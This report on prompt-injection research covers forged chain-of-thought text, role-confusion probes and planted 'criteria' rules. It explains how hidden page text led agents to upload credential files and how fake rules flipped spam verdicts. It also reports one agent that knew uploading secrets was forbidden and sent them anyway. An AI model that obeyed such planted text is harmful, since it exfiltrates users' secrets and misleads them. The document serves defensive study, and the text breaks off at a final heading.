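# Chain-of-Thought Manipulation Through Untrusted Inputs, and Input Sanitisation as a Defence

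## How does untrusted text reach a model's reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The answer depends on these steps, so anyone who can influence them can influence the answer. An outsider can often do this by adding text to something the model will read, such as a web page, an email, a shared file or the output of a software tool. Material that someone other than the user or the developer could have written is called untrusted input.

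Input sanitisation is a defence that removes, neutralises or rewrites suspect parts of untrusted input before the model reads it. It changes only the text, not the model or its permissions.

### One sequence, divided by tags

A language model takes in text as tokens, short chunks that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model's whole input is one sequence of tokens, which includes the system operator's instructions, the user's request, any tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning. Role tags divide this sequence and mark whether each stretch of text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Developers build these tags with special tokens, which are vocabulary items reserved for structure.

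OpenAI (2025) published the full message format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models. One special token opens each message, another separates the header (which names the role) from the content, and another closes the message. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and the model should prioritise them in that order when instructions conflict. The assistant role covers everything the model writes. A further label in the header sorts this output into channels, one for the chain of thought, one mostly for tool calls, and one for the answer that the user sees. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Once the weather tool has replied, the prompt is a single string containing the developer's instructions, the question, a one-line chain of thought about which function to use, the tool call and the reply.

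According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), role tags are meant to make a model respond to user text, use tool text without obeying it, and trust its own reasoning enough to act on it. But the tags are ordinary tokens, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. The paper attributes prompt injection to role confusion, in which the model internally treats text as coming from a source other than its real one.

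### Why the answer depends on the chain of thought

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the output of a reasoning model as T, A = M(x, C), where M is the model, x the prompt, C the context, T the intermediate reasoning and A the answer. In one of their examples, a juggler has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, and half of those are blue. To count the blue golf balls, the model writes that 16 / 2 = 8, then that 8 / 2 = 4, and answers 4. The second division starts from the 8, so if the text had said 6 at that point, the natural continuation would have been 3.

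This dependence comes from the way a language model produces text, one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. *CausalFlip* (2026) treats the reasoning steps s and the answer y as a single output, z = [s; y]. The probability of that output, given the prompt x, is a product with one factor for each token:

P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

The model conditions its answer on both the input x and all of its reasoning s. In an agent, x also contains whatever the tools have returned, including any text that strangers wrote.

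Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how strongly a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut chains off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and looked for the sentence at which its confidence jumped. They call this sentence the commitment boundary, and on average it fell near the middle of the chain. They then took gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, excluding those the model could solve without reasoning, and shifted a fifth of the numbers by between one and five. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary, and in 95% when they came after it. With half of the numbers altered, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

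Reasoning models often recover from errors inserted into their chains of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted a disturbance, such as a wrong step, a made-up fact or a stretch of random characters, at one of five points in each chain, then had the model continue from there eight times. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer in a majority of the eight attempts for nearly every problem. Disturbances did more damage when they came early in the chain or when the model was small.

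The two results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues demanded an answer immediately after the early changes, whereas the models in the other experiment had room to write something like "wait" and repair the damage. Repairing the damage from noise and misleading steps could lengthen the chain of thought by more than 200%. These recovery rates probably overstate how well a model would cope with a planted claim in a document, because a model can check a false step against the mathematics problem but usually has nothing to check a false price on a web page against.

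### One document through an agent's loop

Both teams edited the chain of thought directly, which an outsider normally cannot do. An outsider can instead reach it through an agent, which consists of a language model and software that runs tools for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent. When the software queries the model, it either produces a final message or requests a tool call. After a tool call, the software appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request.

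Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a harmless test page that shows how untrusted text can reach a model. The page imitated a council's page about bin collections, with a subscription of £52 a year. It contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it, most of them invisible to human visitors. One asked the assistant to report that the subscription was free. If a resident asked an agent to summarise such a page, the agent could read instructions that the resident couldn't see.

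1. The agent assembles the first prompt from the system and developer messages and the resident's request. No outsider has written any of it.
2. The model writes a short chain of thought and requests the page.
3. The agent fetches the page and appends its text to the prompt under the tool tag. This is where planted text enters the sequence. In Saxton's test the extraction software ignored the styling that hid the instructions, so four of the six arrived as ordinary page text, no different from the collection days. It discarded the other two, which sat in a code comment and an image description. A sanitiser would do its work just before the agent appends the text.
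4. The model reasons about what it has read. Planted text can now change what the reasoning takes as fact, which rule it applies, or how long it runs.
5. The model acts. It may write the summary, perhaps with the wrong price, or it may call another tool. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists the openings in an agent's tool use: an injected instruction can affect which tool the model selects, which values it passes to that tool, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls.
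6. If the model has called another tool, the loop repeats with a longer prompt. Bolin notes that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Planted text therefore stays in front of the model for the rest of the task, unless the software condenses the history to save space.

The chain of thought stays in the prompt too. OpenAI tells developers who run gpt-oss to drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to pass it back in after a tool call, because the model may need it to continue. The council page arrives under the tool tag, at the bottom of the ranking. If the model repeats the false price in its reasoning, the next prompt contains the claim twice. The second copy is in the model's own words and one rank higher, in the role whose purpose, according to Ye and colleagues, is "to be trusted and executed by later text".

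A model may follow hidden text even when it notices something odd about the document. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five questions. One version had a sixth problem only in the PDF's extractable text, where no human reader would see it. Both assistants recognised that the document was peculiar, but they still solved the sixth problem. The person who set the task had not asked for this, though perhaps neither assistant had much reason to hold back, since solving an extra problem does no harm.

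### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. It means placing text in untrusted input to change what a model does. Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the distinction between data and instructions becomes less clear once an application fetches documents by itself, and they demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also catalogued the ways attackers can deliver the text. An attacker can leave it on a public page for a search to find, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it themselves. Attackers can also hide text in images, encode it, or plant a short passage that makes the model fetch a longer one.

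*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) gives a more recent definition based on authority, in which instructions in outside content influence an agent even though their source has no right to direct it. The definition involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task.

Criminals now use this method. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Mascellino also reported, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026), that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to work on both human readers and AI assistants.

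An attacker only needs to place content somewhere the agent will look, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Researchers usually describe the attacker's access in a threat model, which states whom the system can trust and what the attacker can do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user, the model and the agent's software as trustworthy, but not what the tools return. Its attacker can write to at least one place the agent will read and can try many versions to see which succeed, but does not know the user's exact request or which defence is running. *CounterSteer* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker controls the content of tool results but cannot change the system prompt, the user's message or the tool definitions. Some studies assume an attacker with more access. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second*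 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a setting in which the attacker has the model's weights.

This report covers attacks in which third parties write into a model's inputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish these from jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around the limits set by the model's designer. The report does not cover jailbreaks, or attacks that poison a model's training data or alter its weights.

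### Changing the goal or changing the reasoning

An injection can replace the user's goal. One of Saxton's hidden instructions asked the assistant to email configuration files to an outside address, which was unrelated to the user's request about bins. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) call this goal hijacking in *Reasoning Hijacking*, and contrast it with an attack that leaves the goal alone but corrupts the reasoning that serves it. In their example, an email contains a false rule about what counts as spam. The model filtering the email still sorts mail as the user wanted, but it applies the false rule and lets a spam message through. By their definition, this kind of attack changes the model's verdict without changing the task instruction or ordering a particular verdict.

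A planted statement on the council page that fees had ended last year would work in the same way. The resident would still get a summary, but it would be wrong about the fees. Saxton's request to call the subscription free is a borderline case, since it leaves the task unchanged but contains an instruction.

Liu and colleagues argue that defences built to detect departures from the user's goal can miss corrupted reasoning, because the agent is still pursuing that goal. Evaluations can miss it as well. *PlanGuard* (2026) covers only injections that trigger unauthorised tool calls, on the grounds that deleted files and transferred money are much harder to undo than bad text. *CounterSteer* records cases where injected text leaks into a legitimate tool call, but does not count them as compromises. Prioritising irreversible actions is reasonable, but a defence could do very well on such tests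 even if injected text corrupted the agent's summaries and classifications.

Planted text can cause a wrong action, such as a payment or a leaked file, or a wrong judgement, such as a false summary or a spam message marked safe. It can also waste computation by making the model reason at great length about a simple task. Greshake and colleagues anticipated all of these harms in 2023 in a list of threats that includes data theft, manipulated content and attacks on availability, which make a system slow or useless.

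### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, as the study defines it. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes with the defence on. The two measures need to be read together, because a sanitiser that deleted all web pages would stop every injection they contained but leave the agent unable to summarise any of them.

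Studies define a successful attack differently, so comparing their success rates is risky. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's action. Liu and colleagues count flipped verdicts, but only on inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds a measure for attackers who can retry, which is the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts works.

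A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is revised by the attacker in response to that defence. A low success rate for static attacks shows that a defence stops those particular texts, but it is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who can see that an attempt has failed and write another.

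## Why does a model mistake injected text for its own thinking?

A model is meant to trust its own chain of thought far more than text from a tool, because reasoning would be useless if the model had to re-argue every earlier step. Planted text that passed for the model's own reasoning would therefore escape most of the scrutiny that outside text should get. Ye and colleagues built such an attack, which they named CoT forgery. They attribute its success to role confusion, meaning that the models they studied judge who wrote a passage largely by its style, which an attacker controls.

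### Forged reasoning in a web page

Forged reasoning is injected text written to look like the model's own chain of thought. Ye and colleagues tested it by giving an agent a command-line tool and a workspace containing a file of secret credentials, then asking it to briefly summarise a web page. They prepared two versions of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version hid an ordinary injection, a fake user command to send the credentials to an outside server. The other hid the same kind of command plus a paragraph of forged reasoning, which concluded that sending the file was allowed. Another language model wrote the forgeries by imitating samples of the target model's reasoning. The forgeries were plain prose without role tags, so this test does not measure whether imitation tags would add to the effect. The attackers had no access to the models' weights and did not revise a forgery after seeing it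 fail.

The ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they reached 26%. With forged reasoning added, the rate was 56–70% on every model. An attack counted as a success if the agent tried to send the file, even if the upload failed. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent had noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was forbidden. It then accepted the forged justification and sent the file.

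The main tests used OpenAI models from 2025. Forged reasoning also worked on three models from other developers (GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2), with success rates between 74% and 92%, so the weakness was not limited to one company's training.

The two versions of each page differed in more than style, though, because the forged paragraph also gave the agent a reason to comply. That reason might have worked just as well in any other style.

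### Is it the style or the argument?

Ye and colleagues separated the two with ablations, experiments that change one part of an attack and keep the rest. They ran these in a chat setting, placing the forged reasoning in the user's message next to one of 313 harmful requests. Those attacks are jailbreaks, but they are also relevant to web pages because the user tag, like the tool tag, should mark the text as not written by the model.

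One ablation replaced the plausible justifications in the forged reasoning with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because of the user's clothing or the time of day. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. A model that was weighing the argument should have rejected the absurd versions much more often.

In the other ablation, a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the clipped sentences and stock phrases of the target's reasoning style. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, and success fell on every model.

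Further tests on gpt-oss-20b changed one feature of style at a time. Turning the fragmentary syntax into normal sentences cut success from 61% to 26%. Replacing a two-word phrase that the model often uses in its reasoning cut it to 42%, while replacing "we" and "us" barely lowered it, to 58%.

These results make the persuasion account hard to defend, because one short phrase led to a loss of 19 percentage points while the argument stayed the same. The plain versions may still have lost some force along with their style, since a rewrite can change more than intended.

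### How a role probe works

The ablations show which texts succeed, but not how a model represents them. For that, Ye and colleagues developed role probes. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property from these numbers. The role probe reads which role the model assigns to a token:

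1. Take 250 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long. None of it is conversation.
2. Make five copies of every passage and wrap each copy in a different set of tags: system, user, chain of thought, assistant or tool. This gives about 1,250 sequences.
3. Run them through the model and record the hidden state of each token between the tags, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, train a linear classifier to tell from a hidden state which tags surrounded the token.
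5. Apply the trained classifier to new text.

The classifier gives every role r a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

Here w_r and b_r are the weights and the constant that the classifier learns for role r, and the sum runs over all roles. A token's "CoTness" is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chain-of-thought role. "Userness", "Toolness" and the other scores are defined the same way.

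Using identical passages matters because style varies with the tag in real conversations. Text in user tags tends to contain questions, and text in reasoning tags tends to sound like analysis, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to recognise questions and analysis instead of tags. With five copies of the same passage, the wording doesn't reveal the tag. The team also added random filler to even out the positions of the passages, since a probe might otherwise learn where in the prompt each role usually appears. They accepted a probe only if it worked on both unseen web text and real, correctly tagged conversations.

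The method depends on the model separating roles in a way that a linear classifier can detect. In a longer write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but that fewer did so for reasoning. They describe gpt-oss-20b as especially good at separating all the roles, and most of their CoTness findings come from that model.

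### What happens when tags and style disagree

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each of its two replies. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages scored 3% and the visible answers 5%. They then deleted all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had been trained only on the effect of tags. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a person had typed it. The reasoning again scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

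So writing in the style of reasoning puts the model into much the same internal state as real reasoning tags do, and in this conversation the style outweighed a tag that contradicted it. Very small cues can also contribute, such as a missing space. The first word of gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought directly follows a tag, with no space before it, which makes it a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. "The" raised CoTness strongly only when it had no space before it.

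One conversation is weak evidence, so the team ran a broader test on four open-weight models. They moved user messages from 200 real conversations out of user tags and into tool tags, to mimic a command hidden in a web page.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
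| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it would have dropped to almost zero if the tags had determined the result. The tags lowered it by 3 to 12 percentage points. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, took the paper to show that models give style more weight than the tags, which fits these figures. He also said the paper confirms that a model cannot distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. That claim goes too far, because the experiment tested four existing models and doesn't show what a different training method could achieve.

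The broader test covered text in the style of users and assistants but not reasoning, so the additional evidence on reasoning comes from the attacks themselves. Across the chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries score higher because they exaggerate the typical features of real reasoning. In the web-page attacks, the forged reasoning averaged 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness. The accompanying command scored 51% on Userness and 33% on Toolness, so the tool tag had more effect on the command than on the reasoning.

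Like style, a text's position can mislead a model. The model gpt-oss-20b apparently relied on position to recognise the system role. A correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into a sequence scored only about 5% on "Systemness", while untagged text near the beginning scored far higher.

### Does measured confusion predict success?

If role confusion drives these attacks, injected commands with higher Userness should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with one fixed command to send out a credentials file, which they placed inside 212 different short frames. Some frames stated explicitly that the text came from the user, others labelled it as a tool result or imitated another model's chat format, and some gave no hint about its source. The team made 1,000 attempts with random pairings of frames and web pages, and measured the Userness of the command alone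 before the model had written anything.

Success rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. Simply stating that the text came from the user often raised the score. Frames with this statement made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Perhaps the frames that claimed to come from the user were simply better attacks, and Userness only reflected the claim. The team checked this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success when the others stay fixed. With p as the probability of success, the result was:

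log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 × (claims to be user) − 0.64 × (claims to be tool)

Each term in brackets equals 1 if the frame makes that claim and 0 otherwise. Userness runs from 0 to 1. Among frames that make the same claim, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so the probe captured something that the label alone did not.

CoTness gave a similar result in the chat setting. Across 626 attempts, half with styled forgeries and half with plain rewrites, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

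### Is role confusion the cause?

The ablations show that style is a cause of success in the models tested, because success collapsed when the researchers changed the style but kept the argument. The probe results are weaker evidence that CoTness leads to success. Rewriting a forgery in plain prose lowers both, but this would also happen if style affected each separately.

The style of injected text could plausibly make a model comply even without role confusion. OpenAI trained several of the target models to reason about safety policies before answering. These models may have learned to comply after a passage that sounds like a policy check ending in approval, whoever they take the writer to be. Ye and colleagues changed only the text, so their experiments can't distinguish this habit from role confusion. That would require changing the model's internal representation of the role while leaving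 the text alone.

*CounterSteer*, the Microsoft study whose threat model appeared earlier, tried the internal experiment on two models. On gpt-oss-20b, Userness at all 12 layers examined was higher for attacks that succeeded than for attacks that failed, and pushing the hidden states along the line between "user" and "tool" changed the success rate. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict success, and pushing along the same line did not change the success rate. Pushing along a different direction, derived by comparing injections the model had followed with injections it had resisted, changed the success rate on both models. *CounterSteer* concludes that the role reading is a "model-specific correlate".

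A Qwen3-30B model was also among the four in the tag experiment, where user-style text kept 76% Userness inside tool tags. So a model can apparently show the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured even if that measurement doesn't predict when it will obey. Their prediction experiments used only gpt-oss-20b, so they could not have revealed the difference.

The failure on Qwen3-30B doesn't refute role confusion. A probe may detect a by-product of the model's judgement about a source, and changing the by-product might not change the judgement. But role confusion remains a hypothesis for such a model until someone finds the representation that controls its obedience.

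*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between reading a role and changing behaviour. The researchers gave two smaller models the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A linear probe distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5.) The probe still worked when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training it, while a classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation did no better than guessing. These models therefore held some information about whether a command was an instruction or data. However, the cases differed in the sentence around the command rather than in a role tag, so the result doesn't contradict the tag experiments.

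Yu and colleagues then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the hidden state that lay along the role direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, swapping this part between layers 8 and 16 never changed which tool the model chose, although the probe could already detect the role there. Swapping it between layers 18 and 22 changed 82–98% of choices, while swapping everything else changed 4–7%. Because the prompts in each pair called for different tools, the swap may have transferred more than a role. In a separate test with injected commands, weakening the role signal at layer 24 reduced attack success from 46% to 26% without harming ordinary tasks. This is direct evidence that a role-like signal can influence whether a model obeys, though in one small model.

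Newer models also provide correlational support. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, partly to see whether they could serve as detectors. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen, the probe separated harmless inputs from successful attacks with an AUROC of 0.82, but from failed attacks with only 0.63. On Gemma, the gap was much smaller, at 0.80 and 0.76. Role confusion predicts this pattern, but the study isn't a strict replication because it measured Systemness instead of Userness or CoTness. Gupta and Tembey also warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack could account for some of the gap.

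A model can also adopt injected text partway through its reasoning, with no obvious confusion at the start. *CounterSteer* examined attacks that leave the agent's choice of tool alone but change a value it passes to that tool, such as an address. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its chain of thought and then adopted it, producing the attacker's value roughly 1,300 characters into its output. Linear probes on the prompt could not predict whether this would happen (AUROC 0.45–0.53), but probes at the point where the model wrote the value could (0.82–0.90). By then, the model had already repeated the claim in its own reasoning. For this kind of attack, measurements taken before the model starts writing may be too early to predict the outcome.

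The four models in the tag experiment have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The later studies used models in or below that range, so none of this work shows whether larger models confuse roles in the same way. Outside researchers also cannot use the probes to measure role confusion in closed models such as GPT-5, because they cannot see the hidden states. Role confusion is still a reasonable inference for those models, because forged reasoning worked on them in 2025 and lost its effect when written plainly.

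### Recognising a source or recognising an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist a hidden command to upload a credentials file. In role perception, the model recognises that the command came from a tool, which has no authority to give orders. In attack memorisation, it recognises the command as a familiar kind of attack. Role perception would work however the attacker phrased the command, but Ye and colleagues argue that current defences depend on memorisation. Models score almost perfectly on standard tests, which use known attacks. Nasr and colleagues found, however, that people who could keep adapting their attacks succeeded nearly every time.

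They grant that memorisation works up to a point, but argue that it cannot replace perception because there are so many possible attacks, and training must anticipate each new method and phrasing. They add a problem specific to forged reasoning. If a developer trains a model to distrust text that sounds like a fake chain of thought, and the model can't tell where text came from, it has to distrust its own reasoning too. It would then spend effort checking whether its thoughts were genuine, and might not act on conclusions it had reached correctly. Its chain of thought would also become less reliable for understanding what it does next.

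Commands raise the same difficulty. A model trained to be suspicious of uploads will also be suspicious when its user asks for one. Ye and colleagues object that this training moves control from the user to the model's judgement of what is allowed.

Later developments support part of this argument. According to Ye and colleagues, leading closed models could mostly resist CoT forgery by June 2026. They seemed to do so by detecting that the text did not sound like their own thinking. This is still a judgement about style, so an attacker with a better imitation might get past it. Even so, the training had largely stopped an attack that worked more than half the time in late 2025, which is a substantial gain. The predicted damage to the models' reliance on their own reasoning is plausible, but Ye and colleagues report no measurement of it.

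Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, highlighted the paper's forecast that without genuine role perception, defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game". The forecast assumes that a model can only perceive roles or memorise attacks, but a model could also check whether an action serves the user's request. An agent asked to summarise a page about a railway station has no reason to upload credentials, regardless of who wrote the command or whether the agent has seen a similar attack. This check can also fail, because forged reasoning can give the agent such a reason.

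Knowing where text came from would not settle every case either. Users sometimes tell an agent to follow the instructions in a document, which gives text from a tool some authority. *CounterSteer* counts 36 of the 180 attack cases in its AgentDojo tests as delegated authority of this kind. In these cases, a model that knew the source would still have to work out how much the user meant to allow. Other planted text can mislead a model without having any authority. If the council's page falsely states that the bin subscription is free, a model can correctly treat the statement as outside data and still repeat it, because it relies on outside data for facts.

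## How can injected text change a judgement without giving an order?

A planted rule can do more damage than a single false fact, such as a wrong price on a web page, because the model applies the rule to facts it has read correctly. Criteria injection means planting such rules in the data while leaving the user's task unchanged. Liu and colleagues, who devised the earlier spam-filter example, call the result reasoning hijacking. By their definition, the verdict must change even though the task stays the same and no injected text orders a verdict, so a planted rule that the model ignores doesn't count.

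### A false rule about hyperlinks

Suppose a company uses a model to sort its incoming mail, and a stranger sends an email offering cheap prescription pills, with a phone number to ring. The model would normally recognise an unsolicited advertisement and mark it as spam. Now suppose the stranger adds a line at the bottom claiming that, under current policy, only emails with a clickable link count as spam. The model may then reason like this:

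1. An email is spam only if it contains a link.
2. This email contains no link.
3. So this email is not spam.

Only the first step is false, and it came from the stranger. The second is true, and the third follows from the first two. The added line contained no instruction about what to answer, and the company still gets the verdict it asked for on whether the email is spam.

The false rule that spam must contain links sounds plausible because a lot of spam does, but it treats a common feature as a requirement. An email is spam because it is unwanted or deceptive. Links, urgent wording and impersonal greetings are only clues, and a spam email will usually lack some of them. With a long enough list of clues, nearly every spam email lacks at least one. If 20 clues each appeared in 90% of spam, independently of one another, only about 12% of spam emails (0.9²⁰) would have all 20. For any of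 the other 88%, an attacker could pick a missing clue and present it as a requirement.

Liu and colleagues automated the search for such rules:

1. Show an attacker model labelled examples and ask it which criteria support each label.
2. Sort the criteria for each class into 20 groups of similar ones and keep one from each group. The criteria for spam included an impersonal greeting, urgent language and suspicious links.
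3. Ask the attacker model which criteria for the true class the target text fails. If C is the list of criteria for that class, and g(x, c) is 1 when text x satisfies criterion c and 0 when it doesn't, the usable criteria are M(x) = {c ∈ C : g(x, c) = 0}.
4. Present one or two of these as the official rules, add made-up reasoning that checks the text against them, and append the result to the text.

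The attacker doesn't need to see any of the victim's mail. When Liu and colleagues mined the criteria from 1,000 emails generated by a language model, the attack on real emails worked slightly better than before (97.9% against 96.1%).

### How often the verdict flipped

The tests used 1,000 emails, 1,000 Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or harmless, and 2,000 positive or negative film reviews. Five open-weight models from 2025 took turns as attacker and victim. The success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that flip. A spammer gains only when spam passes as legitimate mail, but the published rates combine flips in both directions.

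With no defence, the attack flipped 94% of Gemma-3-27B's correct verdicts on comments, 94% on reviews and 96% on emails. Liu and colleagues then tried three defences that change only the prompt: warning the model about malicious text, telling it not to obey commands in the data, and repeating the task after the data. The rates on Gemma stayed between 94% and 96%. On the much smaller Qwen3-4B, they ranged from 78% to 93% without a defence and from 73% to 94% with one.

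Such warnings worked better against attacks that gave direct commands. One attack told the model to ignore its instructions and output the wrong label. It flipped all of Gemma's correct verdicts on reviews without a defence, but under 2% with the warning about malicious text in the prompt.

Criteria injection wasn't always the most successful attack. Topic Attack, which leads up to its command through a long invented conversation, flipped every correct verdict on Qwen3-4B, with or without a defensive warning in the prompt. It used about twice as much text as criteria injection, and it was less reliable on Gemma, where the warning cut its success on reviews to 46%.

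Results also varied by model. For each of the five models, at least one combination of task and attacker pushed the rate above 80%, but gpt-oss-20b was unusually resistant on toxic comments, as was Qwen3-30B on reviews. Models tended to be easier to fool on the tasks where they were more accurate (r = 0.62). Liu and colleagues suggest that models handle easy tasks with shortcuts, which an attacker can replace with other shortcuts. The correlation rests on only 15 combinations of model and task, so I would treat it as tentative.

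### What the fabricated reasoning adds

Liu and colleagues also took the attack apart. These are the success rates on Gemma-3-27B with no defence:

| Text added by the attacker | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules that the text fails, with reasoning | 93.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| One rule that the text fails, with reasoning | 91.9% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Two randomly chosen rules, with reasoning | 70.7% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
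| Two rules that the text fails, without reasoning | 54.8% | 58.2% | 45.5% |

Removing the fabricated reasoning lowered the attack's success rate by 36 to 51 percentage points. The third row suggests that the model did little checking of its own, because the fabricated reasoning always claimed that the text failed a rule, even though the text must have satisfied some of the random rules.

The full version of the attack comes close to ordering a verdict, which the definition rules out. It placed its reasoning between fake reasoning tags, attributed the rule to the system's settings and stated the wrong verdict, so it was partly the kind of forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a weaker version on spam, without the tags or the stated verdict. It still flipped 92% of Gemma's correct verdicts, so the attack doesn't depend on stating the verdict.

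The weaker version kept three things that the bare rules lacked: the appeal to system settings, a request to reason step by step, and a sentence pointing out that the email failed the rule. Together they roughly doubled the success rate, from 45.5% to 92.3%, but the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. A rule that claims official backing may be much more dangerous than the same rule without it.

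Liu and colleagues also appended meaningless filler text, which flipped about 30% of verdicts. They take this as evidence that the attack works because of the rule's content, since the filler was just as long. But filler is an awkward baseline for spam, because random text is itself a sign of spam and was among the criteria the attacker model had mined. Some of those flips may have been reasonable judgements about legitimate emails that now contained gibberish.

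### Defences that look for a changed goal

Liu and colleagues added four side instructions to the spam task to check whether the model was still pursuing the user's goal. Under criteria injection, Gemma followed three of them 98% of the time: adding a greeting and a farewell, answering with 1 or 0, and using a fixed data format. It followed the fourth, reporting details about the sender, 76% of the time, compared with 69% without an attack. Under the command-based attacks, it followed none of the four more than 49% of the time. A monitor that checked only whether the model was obeying its user would therefore have detected little wrong during criteria injection.

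Two defences that retrain the model gave mixed results. StruQ trains the model to follow instructions only from a separate, trusted channel, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions.

| Defence and attack | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, criteria injection | 47.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| StruQ, Topic Attack | 12.3% | 7.2% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign, criteria injection | 15.2% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
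| SecAlign, Topic Attack | 15.4% | 3.4% | 84.8% |

Criteria injection succeeded more often than every other attack under StruQ. Under SecAlign, Topic Attack did slightly better than criteria injection on toxic comments and much better on spam. The StruQ results support the argument that defences against goal hijacking miss attacks that corrupt reasoning. The SecAlign results are less clear, since criteria injection succeeded fairly rarely on two of the three tasks. The comparison also has no scores for undefended models, so it doesn't show how much either defence helped.

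The way researchers define prompt injection may lead them to overlook attacks that contain no instruction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the injected instruction, and they assume that every injection contains one. Their categories include "execution rules" and false premises that give a model a reason to comply, but a planted rule that contains no request fits neither very well. Test collections that share their assumption may contain few such attacks.

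All of these results come from classification, where a verdict either changes or doesn't. Liu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to open-ended writing or to agents that work in many steps. Their experiments also don't show how models released in 2026 would respond.

### Irrelevant and lookalike text

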